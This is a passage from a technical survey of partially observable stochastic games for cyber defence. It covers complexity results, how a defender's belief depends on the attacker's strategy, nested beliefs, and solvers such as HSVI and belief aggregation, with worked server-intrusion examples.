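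The hardness proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game for a team of two. Each player learns, bit by bit, the position of a randomly chosen square on a large grid, without learning the other's square, and then names a tile for their own square. If the squares are the same, the tiles must match, and if they are neighbours, the tiles must fit together. To always win, the players must agree in advance on a valid tiling of the entire grid. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, the game takes about 40 steps, but the tiling covers more than a million squares. Deciding whether a valid tiling exists is NEXP-complete, so planning for the team is at least as hard.

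Since NEXP is larger than P, no polynomial-time method for this problem exists. In the worst case, solving it probably takes doubly exponential time.

### An attacker against a defender

Goldsmith and Mundhenk studied games between two teams of k players each. They asked whether one team has policies that give each of its members a positive expected total reward, whatever policies the other team chooses, and proved that this decision problem is NEXP^NP-complete for every k of at least 2. The theorem assumes deterministic policies that map observation histories to actions, a model given in full as tables, and a horizon equal to the length of the model's description.

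The question falls in this class because a program can guess the first team's policies, build the problem that the second team faces against them, and ask the oracle whether the second team has a reply that spoils the result. Guessing takes exponential time because the policies are exponentially long, and the second team's problem is also exponentially large.

The usual cyber game has one attacker and one defender, so k = 1, and the theorem does not cover it. Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved that the problem with one player per side is in NEXP^NP, but not that it is among the hardest problems in that class. Allen (2015) explains in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that the hardness proof relies on a tiling puzzle like the one above, in which teammates answer for different squares without conferring. A lone player would know both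 squares and could invent two tiles that fit together, even if no complete tiling existed.

Allen tried to settle the one-against-one case but reported in 2015 that it was still open. The paper instead proves that a related question is NEXP^NP-complete for teams of any size, including one against one. The question is whether the first player can get a positive expected reward against every policy that is profitable for the opponent. This restriction excludes attackers who would hurt themselves to hurt the defender. In a zero-sum game the question is pointless, because whatever is profitable for one player is a loss for the other.

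These two theorems also leave out randomisation, which a defender may need against an attacker who adapts. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, surveys results for zero-sum games in which both players may randomise. A polynomial-time program receives the moves, decides what each player sees, and determines the winner. Some problems can be restated as whether one player can win such a game with probability at least ½. These are exactly the problems in EXP if both players have perfect recall, and exactly those in PSPACE if both players see everything.

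A short referee program can track exponentially many states, so the EXP result doesn't automatically carry over to a zero-sum POSG given as tables. Zhang and Sandholm point out that solving such a game is at least PSPACE-hard, because POMDPs are a special case. A two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall can also be written as a tree of all possible courses of play, and a linear program finds an equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the tree. With a horizon smaller than the number of states, the tree is at most exponentially large, so exponential time suffices. The problem therefore lies between PSPACE and EXP, but these bounds don't determine exactly where.

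If that is right, planning against one opponent is probably easier in the worst case than planning for a team that can't share its observations, but only when the payoffs are zero-sum. In general-sum games, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even in a single-step game written out as a matrix. An equilibrium always exists, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one.

The defender's problem can still be hard when the attacker sees everything. *Partial Observation Stochastic Games* shows that when one player sees only part of the state and the other sees all of it, deciding whether the first player has a deterministic strategy that wins with probability 1 is EXP-complete. It also shows that tracking which states are possible is not always enough for that player to carry out such a strategy.

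### What acting on histories changes

These theorems also apply to players who act on histories instead of beliefs, because the results for POMDPs, teams and competing teams define a policy as a rule that maps observation histories to actions. Finding the best such rule is the hard part, and a player who could find it would not need a belief.

Shortening the history makes the search for a policy smaller, but the problem remains hard. Goldsmith and Mundhenk show that if the members of a team act only on their latest observations, the team problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete, because the policies are short enough to guess and check in polynomial time. Bose and Ibsen-Jensen (2024), in *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games*, prove that even approximating the best result is NP-hard for a single player without memory trying to reach a target state.

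Forgetting can also make a problem harder. In the refereed games that Feigenbaum describes, if the player trying to win has imperfect recall and its opponent doesn't, the complexity class rises from EXP to NEXP. The method that solves games with perfect recall no longer works. Windowed policies lack perfect recall, so the best one may be harder to find than the best policy with full memory.

A history policy does not need the list of probabilities. For twenty machines, a simulator stores twenty conditions instead of a million probabilities. A learning algorithm can then improve the policy on the histories that come up in play and ignore the vast majority that never do. This makes it possible to train a policy for a large network, but no theorem guarantees that the policy will be close to optimal.

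Escudie and colleagues' conservative policy iteration concentrates on reachable situations, but it still needs the full model and works with occupancy states. It keeps one history policy per player and improves both policies in the situations they lead to. With this approach it reached a horizon of 100 steps on two of the small test games, far beyond HSVI. The resulting strategies were evaluated by exploitability, which is how much players could gain by deviating from them and is zero at an equilibrium. Exploitability was 0.03 in one game, where the game value was 1.06. In the other it was 0.68, where the value was 4.9, so those strategies were still some way from equilibrium.

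## Why does a belief depend on the opponent's strategy?

A defender cannot update its belief from its own observations alone, even if it has enough memory to store the whole list of probabilities. The update also requires the probability of each action the attacker might have taken, which alerts and scans do not measure.

### Where the attacker enters the update

Write d for the defender's action, a for the attacker's, and π(a | s) for the probability that the attacker takes action a in state s. Before looking at the alerts, the defender predicts where the last step has left the network:

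b̄(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ b(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, d, a)

It then multiplies each entry by the probability of the observation it received, and rescales so that the entries add up to 1:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, d) b̄(s′) / Σᵤ P(o | u, d) b̄(u)

This is the earlier update formula with the attacker's move written out. A modeller can estimate P by testing exploits and detectors, but the attacker chooses π. If the observation also depends directly on the attacker's action, as in Hammar and Alpcan's *Scalable Solutions to Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games Through Belief Aggregation* (2026), π also affects the second formula.

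In the single-server example, the defender is sure the server is clean and waits. If the attacker tries to break in with probability q, the predicted probability of a compromise is 0.2q. An alert is five times as likely from a compromised server as from a clean one, so it multiplies the odds of a compromise by five.

| How often the attacker tries | Before checking for an alert | After an alert | After no alert | After alerts at both of the first two steps |
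|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The alert is equally strong evidence against both active attackers. The beliefs differ because the odds it multiplies differ.

### Planning against the wrong attacker

Suppose the game lasts five steps and the defender assumes that the attacker always tries. The defender waits at step 1 and gets an alert, which puts its belief at 0.56. With four steps left, its best plan is to wait once more and reset if another alert appears. A second alert raises the belief to 0.90, and the defender resets the server because the threshold with three steps left is 0.77.

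If the attacker actually tries only a quarter of the time, the correct belief is 0.62. The threshold also changes, falling to 0.69 because a reset lasts longer against a less persistent attacker. The defender should have waited, which would have reduced its expected loss over the last three steps from 2.15 to 1.98. The opposite mistake increases the loss more. A defender who assumes that the attacker tries only occasionally will wait after the second alert. If the attacker in fact always tries, this defender loses 2.81 on average instead of 2.56.

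During the destructive NotPetya attack of 2017, researchers first took the malware for a version of the Petya ransomware, so many organisations responded as they would to extortion. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, blame this mistake for delaying effective responses.

A modeller who doesn't know the attacker's strategy π can assume the attacker plays its equilibrium strategy. The defender's belief is then wrong whenever the attacker departs from the equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, though, a defender who follows a complete equilibrium policy never loses more on average than the value of the game, whatever the attacker does.

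That protection does not extend to a defender who computes the same belief and then plays a best response to the assumed attacker. Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022), in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, illustrate the problem with the game of matching pennies, which carries over to two servers. The attacker secretly picks one server to attack, and the defender then picks one to guard. In equilibrium the attacker tosses a coin, so the defender's belief is 50/50 and guarding the first server every time is as good as any other choice. But an attacker who notices this will always attack the second server and always win. The defender has to toss a coin too, but a calculation that assumes the attacker's coin toss gives no reason to do so, because it rates both servers equally.

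### Beliefs about beliefs

So far the attacker's choice has depended only on the state. An attacker who sees only part of the network bases its choice on its own history, so the defender has to estimate that history as well.

An attacker might try to break in at every step, except that it waits for one step after losing the server. If the defender waits at step 1, sees an alert, resets the server at step 2 and sees no further alert, it can be certain that the server is clean. But the attacker's next move depends on whether it held the server after step 1, which has probability 0.56. If it did, it noticed the reset and will wait, and if it did not, it is unaware of the reset and will try again. The chance of a break-in at step 3 is therefore 0.09, instead of the 0.2 it would be if the attacker were certain to try. If the defender waits at step 3 and sees an alert, its belief that the server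 is compromised should be 0.33, whereas a defender who considers only the state and assumes an attempt at every step arrives at 0.56.

Whether the attacker should lie low depends on how suspicious the defender is, which depends on alerts the attacker can't see. So the attacker needs a belief about the defender's belief, the defender needs a belief about that, and so on without end. *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines a player's belief of order l as a probability distribution over the other players' beliefs of order l − 1, given what that player knows.

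Even when the players start with the same information, their beliefs diverge as soon as their observations differ, as Li, Hammar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conjectural Online Learning with First-order Beliefs in Asymmetric Information Stochastic Games*. Horák and Bošanský (2019) state in *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations* that nested beliefs leave each player with a doubly exponential number of histories to consider.

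The chain of beliefs about beliefs stops in some games. It disappears when one player sees everything the other sees, since that player can compute the other's belief exactly. *Linear-quadratic Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (2023) finds a case in which it stops at the second step. In that case, both players see each other's past actions, and their private signals are independent given the unknown quantity. Each player's belief about the other's belief is then a publicly known function of its own belief. A game in which the intruder's actions are hidden does not meet these conditions.

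### Tracking pairs of histories

One way to avoid the chain is to record how likely each player is to have seen what, instead of asking what each player believes. Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers (2016), in *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information*, describe each stage of a zero-sum POSG by a probability for every pair of action-observation histories, one history per player. This is the occupancy state that the solvers in the previous section use. For the server after step 1, with a waiting defender and an attacker who tries a quarter of the time, it looks like this:

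| Attacker's history | Defender saw an alert | Defender saw no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Tried and got in | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Tried and failed | 0.020 | 0.180 |
| Waited | 0.075 | 0.675 |

The defender's belief after an alert is the first entry divided by its column total, 0.025 / 0.120 ≈ 0.21. Dividing an entry by its row total gives the attacker's belief about the defender, so an attacker who got in puts the probability of an alert at one half. If both players know the table, anyone can use it to calculate their beliefs about each other's beliefs, to any depth.

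To move the table forward one step, Delage and colleagues multiply each entry by the players' action probabilities and by the chance of the new observations. With σ for the table, and π₁ and π₂ for the players' policies, the update is

σ′(h₁a₁o₁, h₂a₂o₂) = σ(h₁, h₂) π₁(a₁ | h₁) π₂(a₂ | h₂) P(o₁, o₂ | h₁, h₂, a₁, a₂)

The last factor doesn't depend on either strategy, because the two histories together already list every action. The strategies appear only as the two middle factors, and a planning program chooses both. The attacker's strategy, which was unknown in the defender's private calculation, is now a variable that the planner optimises.

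Wiggers and colleagues also proved that if σ is split into the probabilities of player 1's histories and the conditional probabilities of player 2's histories given player 1's, the game's value is concave in the first part when the second is fixed. With the players' roles swapped, the value is convex. A solver can use these results to bound the value at a σ it has never visited. Delage and colleagues built a version of HSVI on them and proved that it reaches its target accuracy in finite time.

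This approach is hard to compute because the table grows exponentially with the horizon and there are many possible tables. The bound on the solver's iterations grows with the number of small balls needed to cover the space of these tables. Delage and colleagues say this combinatorial explosion is even worse than in the team problem, because each step offers infinitely many randomised rules.

A player may also be unable to know the table during play, since it depends on rules that the opponent has kept secret. Wiggers and colleagues treated past rules as public. Delage and colleagues dropped that assumption because opponents want to deceive each other. Their solver stores whole strategies so that it can return one that is safe from the first step.

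In *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025) remove the need for a player to know the opponent's rules. Each player keeps the set of all tables compatible with its own past rules, whatever the opponent did. The true table is the only one in both players' sets. The researchers proved that this reformulation preserves the value and equilibria of the original game, and their solver matched or beat earlier methods on standard test games. However, the planner has to reason about a set of tables for each player, and each table is as large as before.

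### Using only what both sides know

A second replacement builds beliefs on shared information. Sang and Maheshwari (2026), in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, describe the standard construction, which divides what each player knows into common information, which both have, and private information. The public belief is a probability distribution over the state and both players' private information, given only the common information. Both players can compute it, so neither has to guess what the other thinks it is.

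Instead of an action, each player chooses a prescription, a rule that gives an action for every private record the player might have. The player then takes the action prescribed for its actual record. At the tenth decision, the server's defender could have seen any of 512 sequences of alerts, and a prescription assigns "wait" or "reset" to each. That makes 2⁵¹² possible prescriptions, a number with 155 digits, and the number grows with the length of the game. The public belief can also take uncountably many values.

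The construction described by Sang and Maheshwari also requires that the public belief not depend on the players' strategies. This holds if both players see every action and observation, because the update then uses the action taken instead of its probability. The server game violates this condition because the chance that the attacker is inside depends on how often it tries to get in. Some versions avoid the condition by assuming that both players publicly commit to their policies. Escudie and colleagues object that strategies computed this way may be highly exploitable in the original game, where players don't announce their policies.

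Horák and Bošanský make more progress by restricting the game so that each player knows its own condition exactly and every signal about the opponent's condition is public. A player who also knows the opponent's strategy for the current step can then rebuild the opponent's belief. Their algorithm closely approximates the value of games with hundreds of states. An intrusion fits this model only if the attacker can see the defender's alerts, which is a strong assumption unless the attacker is an insider.

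### Stopping at a finite depth

An interactive POMDP keeps the nested beliefs only up to a chosen level. A level 0 player treats its problem as an ordinary POMDP. A level 1 player has a belief about the state and about which level 0 model describes its opponent. A level 2 player does the same with level 1 models, and so on. To update its belief, a player solves each candidate model to predict the opponent's actions, then works out what the opponent would have observed and how the opponent's beliefs would have changed.

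Shinde and Doshi (2024) use this method in *Modeling Cognitive Biases in Decision-Theoretic Planning for Active Cyber Deception* to study attackers who misread a defender. A host is either a critical system or a honeypot, a decoy set up to attract intruders. An active defender protects critical systems and leaves honeypots alone, while a passive defender never intervenes. The attacker initially considers the two kinds of host equally likely, and the two kinds of defender equally likely. It then finds itself on a honeypot and sees the defender do nothing. A rational attacker learns nothing about the defender from this, since both kinds would do nothing there.

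If an attacker who has never heard of honeypots expects an active defender to intervene on half of all hosts, seeing no intervention on one host raises its belief that the defender is passive from 1/2 to 2/3. In simulations, a defender reasoning one level above the attacker could predict this error and exploit it to prolong the attack, which gave the defender more time to work out the attacker's goal.

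Nested modelling of the opponent takes a lot of computation because each level multiplies the work. With ten candidate models at each of three levels, a planner may have to solve a thousand POMDPs at the bottom. The number of beliefs to consider also grows with each observation the opponent might have made. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) shows that beliefs nested two or more levels deep can't, in their general form, assign a probability to every lower-level belief, so modellers have to restrict how complex the nested beliefs may be. The choice of depth is also an assumption about the opponent, and the model doesn't cover an attacker who reasons one level deeper than the defender allowed for.

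### Learning about the attacker during play

The defender can also revise its assumption about the attacker as evidence comes in. Hammar, Li and colleagues do this with a method called conjectural online learning. The defender has a list of candidate attackers, each with a probability, and the candidates differ in how many steps ahead they plan. At each step the defender

1. multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that this candidate would have led to the alerts just seen, and rescales,
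2. draws one candidate at random according to those probabilities and updates its belief about the network with that candidate's strategy,
3. searches a few steps ahead for its best action against that candidate, assuming that it will follow a fixed base strategy afterwards.

The experiment tested the method on a virtual copy of an organisation's network with 64 servers and ten types of intrusion. The state is the number of compromised servers, and one recovery action resets it to zero. The defender sees only a weighted count of alerts. The attacker sees everything, so there are no nested beliefs here.

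Hammar and colleagues prove that the probabilities concentrate on the candidates whose predicted alerts are closest to the real ones. The true attacker need not be among them, and may not be on the list at all. The theorem does not show that the players' strategies will settle, but if they do, they settle on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which each player responds as well as it can to the conjecture that best fits its own observations.

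When both players have only partial information, a wrong candidate can score higher than the attacker's true strategy, even if the true strategy is on the defender's list. Li and colleagues attribute this to the defender calculating what each candidate would do given the defender's own belief. The real attacker acts on a different belief, so a wrong candidate may predict the alerts better. The paper's proof about the limiting equilibrium covers only the special case in which the state is drawn anew at every step and both players see all past actions.

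In the experiments, the defender needed 5 steps to work out whether the attacker planned one step ahead or two, and 18 steps to work out how many legitimate clients were using the network. The further its conjecture was from the truth, the more it lost. When the number of clients changed at every step, its conjecture never converged.

Convergence took 6.7 minutes with two candidate attackers, 39 with four and 137 with eight. Fictitious play, in which each player responds to the opponent's average past strategy, took about 4,800 minutes to come close to converging. Hammar and colleagues caution that the times are not directly comparable, because the methods compute different kinds of solution under different assumptions about what the players know.

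The guarantee on the strategy's quality is weak for short searches. If the conjecture predicts the game correctly for the ℓ steps of the search, the new strategy's distance from the best possible cost is at most 2γ^ℓ / (1 − γ) times the base strategy's. With γ = 0.9, that factor is 18 for a one-step search and falls below 1 only at 29 steps, which is impractical because computing time grows exponentially with ℓ. The defender may still do well in practice for reasons the bound does not cover.

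### Where a history policy gets its opponent model

A defender running a policy that maps histories to actions does not need to estimate the probability of a compromise or guess how the attacker behaves. In the five-step game, such a policy lists either "reset" or "wait" for the history "waited twice, saw an alert both times", and the defender looks up that action.

Training determines the entry, however, and during training the defender has to play against someone. The expected losses over the remaining three steps are:

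| Attackers met in training | Loss if the defender waits | Loss if it resets now | Entry learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tries | 2.81 | 2.56 | Reset |
| Tries a quarter of the time | 1.98 | 2.15 | Wait |
| Half of each | 2.58 | 2.45 | Reset |

In the last row, two consecutive alerts are 2.7 times as likely with the persistent attacker as with the occasional one. About 73 per cent of the training runs that reach this entry therefore involve the persistent attacker, and the average loss is weighted accordingly. The learning algorithm never computes this percentage, which results from which runs happen to produce two alerts. The mix of training opponents thus serves the same purpose as the list of candidates and starting probabilities in conjectural online learning, but nobody has to write it down as an assumption.

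A wrong assumption about the attacker's strategy π is harder to find and correct in a trained observation-history policy than in an explicit belief. A defender who uses the belief formula can replace π and recompute the belief at once, although it still needs a new plan. A defender with a trained policy has to train again, and it can't tell from the policy which attackers it was trained against. If it faces an attacker unlike any of those, it will still look up an action for its observation history and take it.

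Training against only the latest opponent doesn't solve the problem. When Hammar and colleagues had the attacker and defender take turns learning best responses to each other, the defender's cost kept oscillating, apparently because the two sides were cycling through the same few strategies. Methods that train against a growing pool of opponents also compute the mix of opponents to train against.

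## In which cyber games can beliefs still be used?

Planning with beliefs is easier when one player sees everything the other sees, because the chain of beliefs about beliefs then stops. Such a game is called a one-sided POSG, and in cyber models the better-informed player is usually the attacker. The attacker knows everything except the action the defender is choosing at the current step, including the true state of the network, every alert the defender has received and every action the defender has taken.

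The attacker can compute the defender's belief, so both players can treat that belief as the current position in the game, although only the attacker knows the true state.

### The Shapley equation

Shapley's method for games with a visible state carries over once the belief replaces the state. Let V*(b) be the highest expected total reward that the defender can guarantee when play starts from belief b. It satisfies the Shapley equation, which Hammar and Alpcan write for one-sided games as

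V*(b) = max over μ₁, min over μ₂ of E[ r(s, a₁, a₂) + γ V*(b′) ]

μ₁ gives the probability of each defender action at this step, and μ₂ gives the probability of each attacker action in each state. The reward for the step is r, the discount factor is γ, and b′ is the defender's belief after the next observation. The defender chooses μ₁ to maximize the expression, and the attacker chooses μ₂ to minimize it.

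The attacker's action changes the network and the reward, and its probability of acting changes b′. In the server example, one alert raises the defender's belief to 0.56 if the attacker always tries to break in, but only to 0.21 if it tries a quarter of the time. An aggressive attacker does more damage now but makes the defender quicker to believe the next alert, and the equation accounts for this tradeoff.

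A planner can solve the equation by guessing V*, substituting the guess into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. But each round has to compute a new value for every belief, and there are infinitely many beliefs.

### Closing the gap between two bounds

Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) avoids this by computing values only at beliefs that matter for the starting position. Smith and Simmons introduced it for POMDPs in 2004, and Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček adapted it to one-sided POSGs in 2017. HSVI keeps a lower and an upper bound on V* and narrows the gap between them.

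The lower bound comes from a set of defender strategies. When the defender commits to one, the attacker, who knows the state, can choose a best reply for each state separately. The defender's guaranteed reward is therefore linear in the belief, like the expected loss of a fixed plan in the server game. At each belief, V* is the maximum of these linear functions over all defender strategies, so the maximum over any few of them is a lower bound.

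A function built this way is convex, which means a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. So if the planner has upper bounds on V* at a few beliefs, it can join them with straight lines to get an upper bound for all the beliefs in between.

The search starts at the initial belief and solves the current step's game twice, once with each bound in place of V*. Each solve is a linear program, which standard software can handle. The search then moves to the possible next belief where the gap between the bounds most exceeds the allowed gap. The allowed gap at depth t is ε/γᵗ, where ε is the accuracy the user wants at the start. It widens with depth because discounting shrinks distant errors. With γ = 0.99, for example, the gap 100 steps ahead may be 2.7 times as wide as at the start. When the search reaches a belief whose gap is acceptable, it goes back along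 its path and tightens both bounds at every belief it visited. It repeats this until the gap at the initial belief is at most ε.

Horák and Bošanský prove that the search ends after finitely many passes for their related class of games with public observations. Each pass must end because the allowed gap keeps growing with depth, while the true gap cannot exceed the difference between the largest and smallest possible total rewards. An update at one belief also makes the gap acceptable at every other belief within a small fixed distance. Only finitely many beliefs can be at least that far apart, so eventually no beliefs need an update.

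That number grows exponentially with the number of states, which is one reason HSVI is limited to small games. Another is that its linear programs need a variable for every combination of defender action, observation and next state. Horák and Bošanský's version for public observations took 307 seconds on a patrolling game with 11 locations and 11,004 seconds on one with 13. In both runs, 85 per cent of the time went into working with the stored bounds, which grow as the search proceeds.

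### One infection probability per machine

*Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2019) shrinks the belief itself. Its game models lateral movement, in which an attacker uses one compromised machine to reach the next. The attacker starts with an entry machine. At each stage, it picks a path to a target from any machine it holds, while the defender places a honeypot on one connection. If the path avoids the honeypot, the attacker reaches the target and the game ends. Otherwise, the attacker incurs a penalty and the defender learns where the attacker was caught. The attacker keeps every machine it has infected and can choose a new path, and the defender can move the honeypot.

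Each connection has a cost for the attacker, and the defender's reward is the attacker's total cost. In the experiments, the connection from machine 3 to machine 5 had a cost of 2 normally and 10 with a honeypot on it.

A state is a set of infected machines, so a network of 17 machines has up to 32,769 states. The compact method instead stores 17 numbers, each machine's probability of being infected. These probabilities don't determine the belief, as the earlier example of the office computer and the database showed. If the office computer is infected with probability 0.5 and the database with probability 0.25, the probability that both are infected could be anything from 0 to 0.25.

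Horák and colleagues handle this by letting the attacker choose, among all beliefs that fit the stored probabilities, the one that is worst for the defender. This extra freedom can only help the attacker, so the compact game never overstates what the defender can achieve. They prove this and also show that the compact value function is still convex, so HSVI can run on it after some changes. They also rewrite the linear program so that it no longer lists the states and uses only the probability of each attack path and the probability that each machine is infected when the attacker takes that path.

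They tested the method on random networks, using a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. The original HSVI ran out of memory on half the networks with 11 machines, while the compact version never needed more than one gigabyte, even with 17 machines. The original was sometimes faster on the smallest networks. They also compared the strategies from the two methods on 100 networks of each size from 5 to 10 machines, and the compact strategy was never more than 1 per cent from the optimum.

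Nobody could run the same check on larger networks, because the original method is too slow to supply the reference value. The result may also depend on the game. In this game, infecting another machine can only make the attacker's route easier, and the method uses this fact to build its upper bound. In a game where the defender's best move depends heavily on which machines are infected together, assuming the worst combination could worsen the result by much more than 1 per cent.

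### When to act: thresholds on the belief

Beliefs also stay manageable when the game models only whether an intrusion is under way, as in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023). The state is "no intrusion", "intrusion" or "game over", so the defender's belief is a single number b, the probability of an intrusion.

The attacker decides when to start the intrusion and when to abandon it. The defender has seven actions, which it must use in a fixed order. The first is revoking user certificates, and the last is blocking all traffic from outside, which also cuts off the organisation's customers. At each step the defender either takes the next action or waits. It earns a reward for acting during an intrusion, and is penalised for acting when there is none and for every step in which it lets an intrusion continue. This is an optimal stopping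 problem, meaning that the only choice is when to act.

Hammar and Stadler prove that against any fixed attacker strategy the defender has a best response of a simple form. With l actions left, it acts exactly when b is at least some threshold α_l, and

α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ α₇

A defender with one action left therefore waits for stronger evidence than a defender with all seven left. The server game had a similar threshold. With three steps left, the defender should reset the server if its belief is above 0.77. If the defender's probability of acting rises with its belief, the attacker's best response also has thresholds. The attacker starts an intrusion when the defender is unlikely to act and abandons it when the defender is likely to act.

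The defender's theorem requires that more alerts in a step point more strongly to an intrusion. Hammar and Stadler checked this condition on an emulated network of 31 devices, using alert counts from 23,000 steps of 30 seconds each. The condition consists of about 72 million inequalities, and almost all of them held.

Thresholds make the search for a strategy much smaller. A defender's best response needs only 7 thresholds, one for each possible number of defensive actions left, and an attacker's needs 14, two for each. In the learning algorithm, threshold fictitious self-play, the players take turns learning the thresholds that do best against the opponent's current strategy. Each player's strategy is then a random choice among all the thresholds it has learned so far. For the defender, this gives a probability of acting that rises smoothly with the belief. A training run of 500 rounds took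 about five hours.

Intrusions lasted two steps on average with the learned defender and three with a rule based on Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system. They lasted close to zero steps with a rule that acted on any alert, but only because that rule tended to use up all its actions before an intrusion began, and it blocked nearly all traffic.

The game was worst for the defender when b was about 0.25. Hammar and Stadler suggest that the attacker wants the defender to be unsure, but not so suspicious that it uses up its defences before the attack begins.

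HSVI also reaches an error below 5 within an hour on this game, because the belief is only one number. The belief is that small because the model leaves out which machines the attacker controls and has the attacker run commands drawn at random from a list during an intrusion.

### Splitting the network into single machines

*Scalable Learning of Intrusion Response through Recursive Decomposition* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) models individual machines again by breaking a large game into many small ones. Its target network has 64 nodes, grouped into workflows, sets of nodes that together provide a service. Each node has a network zone and two flags for whether the attacker has discovered it and whether the attacker has compromised it. With ten zones, a node can be in 40 states and the network in about 3 × 10¹⁰².

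Both players in this game see all the alerts, but the attacker doesn't see which zone a node is in and the defender doesn't see the two flags. So the game is not strictly one-sided, and it belongs to Horák and Bošanský's class of games with public observations.

The decomposition has three steps:

1. Workflows share no nodes, so each workflow becomes a separate game.
2. Within a workflow, each node becomes its own game. A node's contribution to the service depends on the nodes it connects through, and Hammar and Stadler adjust the rewards of the small games to account for this. They prove that the best responses for the single nodes, put together, are a best response in the full game.
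3. For each node, the question of which defensive action to take separates from the question of when to take it. Every defensive action removes the attacker from the node, so the best action doesn't depend on how likely a compromise was. Only the timing depends on the belief.

The belief about one node covers three possibilities (undiscovered, discovered and compromised), so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Under the same kind of condition on the alerts as before, a curve divides the triangle into a region where the defender should wait and a region where it should act. The learning algorithm approximates this curve with a straight line. The node games can be solved in parallel, and the size of each game doesn't grow with the network.

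The proof relies on the strong assumption that a node's condition depends only on its own previous condition and the actions taken on that node. An attacker in this model can therefore compromise the database without first controlling the office computer. Lateral movement, the subject of Horák and colleagues' honeypot game, violates this assumption. The method suits networks whose nodes the attacker can reach independently, where it removes the exponential growth.

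### Rounding beliefs to a finite list

Hammar and Alpcan's method, Shapley iteration with aggregated beliefs (SAB), doesn't need a special structure in the network. It replaces the infinitely many beliefs with a finite list of representative ones:

1. Choose the representative beliefs, for example all those whose probabilities are multiples of 1/ρ for some whole number ρ.
2. Assign every other belief to its nearest representative.
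3. Build a new game whose states are the representatives. After each step, compute the next belief exactly with Bayes' rule, then round it to its representative.
4. Give every representative a starting value and apply the Shapley equation again and again, solving one linear program per representative in each round. Stop when no value changes by more than a small amount.
5. Use the value of the nearest representative as the estimate for any belief.

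Step 4 always converges, because each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. It can be slow, though. With γ = 0.99, cutting the error to a thousandth of its starting value may take 688 rounds.

Rounding also introduces an error that more rounds don't remove. Call the set of beliefs that share a representative a cell, and let e be the largest difference in the true value V* between two beliefs in the same cell. Hammar and Alpcan prove that the estimate at any belief is off by at most

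e / (1 − γ)

Each rounding shifts the value by at most e, and rounding happens at every step, so the total discounted error is at most e + γe + γ²e + … With a discount factor of 0.99, as in the experiments, this bound is 100 times e. If the value varies by 0.2 within a cell, the bound is 20.

In a two-state game small enough to solve almost exactly, the actual error was well below the bound. Both fell as the grid became finer, and Hammar and Alpcan prove that the error of a uniform grid goes to zero as ρ grows. In a large game nobody can calculate the bound, because e depends on the value function that the method is meant to find.

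The experiments used three kinds of game. In an intrusion game, the defender can restore all components at once, and the attacker compromises one more with probability 0.2 per attempt. In a pursuit game, a searcher hunts an evader on a grid. In a patrolling game, a guard visits targets, and the attacker needs three undetected steps at one of them. Each came in four small sizes. The average times to reach an error of 10 or less were:

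| Game | SAB | HSVI |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 6.9 seconds | 10.6 seconds |
| Pursuit | 35.3 seconds | 153.9 seconds |
| Patrolling | 55.8 seconds | 321.9 seconds |
| Average of the three | 32.6 seconds | 162.1 seconds |

SAB needed a fifth of HSVI's time on average, but most of this advantage comes from the pursuit and patrolling games. On the intrusion game, the only one about computer security, it took about a third less time. The target error of 10 is also loose. In the smallest intrusion game, the value ranges from roughly −24 to −16 depending on the belief, so an estimate could be off by more than the difference between the best and worst beliefs. Given enough time, HSVI reached slightly lower errors than SAB. Hammar and Alpcan recommend SAB for a quick estimate and HSVI for an exact one.

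The main attraction of SAB is that the modeller can choose the list of beliefs. Hammar and Alpcan did this for an intrusion game with 500 components and 10,000 possible alert levels, which is far too large for HSVI. The state is the number of compromised components, from 0 to 500. A grid with probabilities in multiples of 0.1 would have about 3 × 10²⁰ beliefs. They used 100 beliefs, each of which puts all its probability on "none compromised" and "one compromised". This works because a recovery restores every component, so most of the time the defender is unsure only whether a first break-in has happened since the last recovery.

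On this game, SAB reached low exploitability sooner than neural fictitious self-play, a reinforcement learning method with no guarantee. Exploitability was approximated by using reinforcement learning to find deviations that exploit each strategy. If a better deviation exists than the one found, the true exploitability is higher.

The game is also simple for one with 500 components, because it doesn't record which of them the attacker holds. A version that did would have 2⁵⁰⁰ states. A modeller who needs that detail can approximate the belief with a particle filter, which uses a sample of possible states, as researchers have done for the CAGE Challenge 2 network.

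### The price of assuming an all-seeing attacker

All these methods except the decomposition into single nodes assume, like conjectural online learning, that the attacker sees the state and the defender's alerts. Hammar and Stadler (2022) point out in *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* that this assumption forces the defender to find strategies that also work against insiders.

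Assuming that the attacker observes the full game gives the defender a guarantee. Khakpour and Parker (2022), in *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis*, ask questions such as whether the defender can keep the probability of a compromise below 0.1. They point out that a defender who succeeds against an attacker with full observation also succeeds against one who sees only part of the game, because a fully informed attacker can do anything a less informed one can by ignoring some of what it sees.

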